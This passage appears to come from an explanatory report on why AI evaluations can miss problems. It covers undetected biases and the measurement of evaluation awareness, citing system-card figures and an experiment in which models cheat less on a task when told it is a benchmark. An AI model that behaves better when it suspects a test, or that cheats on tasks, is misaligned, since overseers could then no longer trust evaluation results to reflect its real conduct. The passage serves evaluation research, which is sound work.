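If the developers confirm no features, they have learned only that the features they tried showed no detectable difference on the inputs they tried. A difference may have to be very large to be detected, as in the JANUS audits, where it had to be about 36 points or more.

A search can also miss effects for reasons unrelated to sample size. Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to be biased in 40 ways, and their pipeline found 34 of them. The pipeline is meant to find only biases that the model does not mention, and it missed the other six because it wrongly judged that the model had mentioned them. In their main results tables, "n.s." can mean either that a feature had no significant effect on a model or that the pipeline never proposed that feature for it. Readers who take every "n.s." as a negative result will overestimate what the search covered.

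The hiring experiments show how much the inputs matter, because Karvonen and Marks would have reported almost no racial gap if they had stopped at simple prompts. The outcome also has to vary for a gap to appear. When they told Claude 4 Sonnet to accept only the top 10% of candidates, it rejected nearly everyone, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that condition.

Some features hardly vary in the test data. One candidate in the JANUS audit of MuSiQue was whether the paragraphs needed for an answer were far apart. This was true of 141 of the 150 questions, so the auditors excluded the feature. With only nine questions in the other group, a difference would have had to be about 33 points to be significant, even without a correction for multiple comparisons.

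### When every input is a test

Whether an input looks like a test may be the most important feature that barely varies. If every input in an evaluation looks like a test, the results contain no information about inputs that don't. An assistant that never deviates on 1,000 such prompts probably deviates on fewer than 0.3% of prompts of that kind, but its rate on other prompts could be anything. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

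Developers now publish measurements of how often their models recognize evaluations, usually in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with access to the model's internal activity review transcripts of automated audits. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, which quotes the system card, the shares of transcripts with such a score were as follows:

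| Model | Share of audit transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 said significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested. OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to highlights from its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discussed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

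The 43% combines choices of every kind, so it does not estimate how much better Mythos 5.2 behaves during tests. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about the direction or size of the effect. The figure also covers only audits, and without the same measurement on ordinary conversations, nobody can tell from it how well the model distinguishes tests from real use.

An experiment that changes only this feature is more informative. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task it could complete by cheating, with and without a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line reduced the model's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The earlier Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%.

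The post calls these results very tentative, and they come from a single environment. Another possible explanation is that a line about measuring behavior reminds the model to behave well, whether or not it believes the task is a test. Testing a control line that requests honest work without mentioning a benchmark would help separate the two explanations. If the control line reduced cheating just as much, the experiment would be weak evidence that recognizing a test changes what Fable 5.2 does.

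The developers of the fictional assistant could run the same kind of experiment on real users' requests, adding a mention of testing to one copy of each request and a neutral sentence of the same length to the other. They should also grade a random sample of ordinary conversations, because the experiment will show no difference if the assistant already suspects a test in both copies. In that case, only its behavior in real use can show how often it deviates when it does not suspect a test.
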